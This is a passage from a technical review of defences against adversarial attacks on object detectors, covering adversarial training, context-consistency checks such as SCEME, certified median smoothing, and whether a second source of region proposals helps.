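The R-AP column doesn't show that the method protects an RPN, because SSD has none. Zhang and Wang must have applied R-AP's losses to SSD's outputs, since R-AP perturbations from a Faster R-CNN barely affected SSD in Chow and colleagues' tests. R-AP was also the weakest attack on the trained detector. On VOC it removed 3 points, compared with 19 for the classification attack, so a good score against R-AP is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

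*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) points out that either loss can grow without limit and dominate the sum, much as the shape loss probably does in R-AP. It therefore clips each loss. It also balances the losses across classes so that common classes don't dominate.

### Stronger tests and robust backbones

Li, Chen and Hu re-tested these defences with 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the maximum change allowed per pixel. Earlier tests had used steps as large as that maximum. With a maximum of 8 and steps of 8, a pixel that starts unchanged can only be shifted by −8, 0 or +8, while steps of 2 allow finer adjustments.

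The smaller steps defeated RobustDet, a defence from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022). RobustDet is designed to recognise attacked images and process them differently. The paper reported 41.5% mAP under a classification attack, but in the re-test RobustDet scored 0.7%, less than the 1.3% of an ordinary SSD. Li, Chen and Hu found that the part that recognises attacks responded only to large changes, so a series of small steps could get past it.

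They also trained a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. The table gives its mAP on VOC, in per cent, with a limit of 8. The last column shows results for an attack on both losses, weighted by class. A "robust backbone" starts from classifier weights adversarially trained on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
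| Clean images | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Class-aware method | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Attacks on the whole loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Zhang and Wang's method, robust backbone | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Attacks on the whole loss, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

The advantage that Zhang and Wang found on SSD disappears here, since attacking the whole loss works about as well. The robust backbone matters much more, adding 13 points under the classification attack and halving the drop in clean mAP from about 22 points to 11.

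Adversarial training is usually slow because each weight update needs a new multi-step attack. Li, Chen and Hu used a faster version in which one gradient computation updates both the perturbation and the weights. It matched 10-step PGD training, which takes about 10 times as long.

The best Faster R-CNN in the 2025 version of the paper has a deeper ConvNeXt-T backbone and a narrower RPN and second stage, with 192 channels instead of 256. On COCO with a limit of 4, it scores 56.5% on clean images and 33.3% under the classification attack, compared with 55.4% and 32.4% before the redesign. The gain is small, but the narrower RPN didn't make the detector less robust.

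It is unclear whether this training covers the RPN. The paper defines the loss as a classification term plus a localisation term and doesn't mention the RPN's losses separately. Faster R-CNN training normally includes them, so the training attacks may have raised them too. But none of the test attacks targets only objectness scores or intermediate features, so these results don't show how the detector would perform against R-AP's score loss or TransRPN. A robust backbone would probably help against both, because any perturbation has to pass through it.

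*PBCAT* (2025) extends adversarial training to patches and other attacks that an attacker could carry out physically. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, instead limit how strongly a detector can respond to any small change. A network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

If a network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is 1, its output can't change by more than the length of the perturbation. Lébé and colleagues build an SSD almost entirely from layers that satisfy this condition. With adversarial training, it scores up to 15 points higher on VOC than an ordinary adversarially trained SSD under attacks that weren't used to train either detector.

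LipSSD uses SSD partly because proposals and region pooling are harder to control. In a Faster R-CNN, a tiny change in score can move a box from rank 300 to 301, so the second stage's input can change abruptly. LipSSD also leaves the layers that predict boxes unconstrained, so its limit doesn't cover the box offsets that R-AP's shape loss attacks.

### Checking whether a detection fits its context

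Another defence leaves the detector unchanged and checks its results for suspicious ones. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a stop sign that an attack makes the detector label as a speed limit sign. A pedestrian crossing next to the sign would make that label implausible.

SCEME connects every proposal in a Faster R-CNN to all the others and to the scene as a whole. A small recurrent network updates each proposal's features with information from the other proposals and the scene. The proposal's original features and the values that controlled this update form its context profile. For each class, SCEME uses profiles from clean images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a profile and then tries to reconstruct it. If the detector labels a region "speed limit sign" but the autoencoder for that class reconstructs the region's profile badly,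 SCEME flags the region.

SCEME's reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 over six kinds of attack on VOC and COCO. The AUC is the probability that an attacked region gets a higher reconstruction error than a clean one. An adapted classifier defence that doesn't use context scored between 0.54 and 0.78.

A defence with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. SCEME caught 74% of 1,000 attacked stop signs when it wrongly flagged 1% of clean regions. If a clean image has 100 proposals on its objects, that rate produces one false alarm per image on average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, SCEME caught 54% of the attacked signs.

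Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test SCEME against attacks on the RPN. They stated that no attacks on the first stage existed, although Li and colleagues had published R-AP two years earlier. The omission matters because SCEME can only examine regions that the RPN proposes. In the tests of hiding attacks, fewer than 1% of the hidden objects had no proposal, whereas an attack on the RPN would try to leave every object without one. SCEME also worked better when an object had more proposals.

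The test attacks changed pixels only inside one object's box, leaving most of the context intact. R-AP and TransRPN change the whole image, so they could also damage the features of neighbouring objects. The attacker also targeted only the detector and did not try to fool SCEME. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks designed to evade context checks.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a check for disagreement between vision tasks. The check flags more attacked images than a Faster R-CNN trained with RobustDet does, but this is a weak comparison because RobustDet performed poorly in Li, Chen and Hu's tests.

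### Certified detection by median smoothing

A certified defence provides a guarantee that holds for every perturbation up to a given size, whichever part of the detector the attack targets. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) achieve this by treating the whole detector, including its RPN, as a black box. They make 2,000 copies of an image, add random noise to each separately, remove most of the noise with a denoising network, run the detector on each copy and take the median of each box coordinate.

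The median is useful because a few wild boxes barely affect it. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has length less than $\epsilon$, the median under attack must stay between these two percentiles of the results for the original image:

$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.36$, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the left edge of a dog's box lies between pixels 240 and 265 at those percentiles, no perturbation within the limit can push its median outside that range.

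A detection counts as certified if the worst box within all four ranges still has an IoU above 0.5 with the object and the label can't change. The table gives average precision (AP) on COCO in per cent. Certified AP is a guaranteed minimum under attack.

| Detector | Original, clean | Smoothed, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
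| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

The two detectors with an RPN have the lowest certified scores, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps noise changes which proposals reach the second stage, so the final boxes vary more between copies, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The guarantee covers only tiny perturbations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a length of 0.36 corresponds to about 92 on the usual 0–255 scale. On a 640 × 480 colour image, this is a root-mean-square change of about 0.1 per value. One R-AP step has a length of 30, so the guarantee covers about three of the attack's 210 steps. TransRPN's limit of 15 per pixel allows a perturbation more than 150 times as long as the guarantee covers.

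The smoothed detector may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. A DAG attack within the limit lowered the smoothed YOLOv3's recall by only 1.1%, though Chiang and colleagues estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies. They did not test an attack on an RPN, but the guarantee covers any such attack within the limit. Running the detector 2,000 times would take almost five minutes at the 0.14 seconds per image that Chow and colleagues measured for a Faster R-CNN.

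### Would a second source of proposals help?

If the RPN is a single point of failure, a detector could combine its proposals with boxes from an independent source. Suppose an attack leaves usable RPN boxes on only 10% of objects, while the second source covers 80%. If the two fail independently, together they cover 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 82% of objects.

Selective Search would be one candidate because it doesn't use the detector's backbone. But it might not be reliable under attack, since Hosang and colleagues found most older proposal methods unstable.

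DetectorGuard checks a detector's boxes against the output of a separate, robust image classifier. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the classifier estimates objectness at each location. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when a location has high objectness but no box to explain it, which suggests that an attack has hidden an object. The guarantee applies to patches that hide objects, not to perturbations like R-AP's that cover the whole image.

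A second RPN on the same backbone would be much less useful, because a perturbation that corrupts the shared features could disable both RPNs, and coverage might stay close to 10%. Even if the boxes came from an independent source, the second stage would still use the damaged features. This can be a serious problem, as LGP succeeds against Sparse R-CNN even though no attack can alter that detector's starting boxes.

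Giving the second source its own backbone would protect the proposals better, but the second stage would still depend on the features it receives. An attacker with access to all the weights could also attack both backbones at once by adding their losses.

The detector also needs a rule for combining the two sources. If it accepts boxes from either source, an attacker has to defeat both to hide an object but only one to add false proposals. If it accepts only boxes that both sources agree on, false proposals are harder to add, but defeating either source is enough to hide an object.
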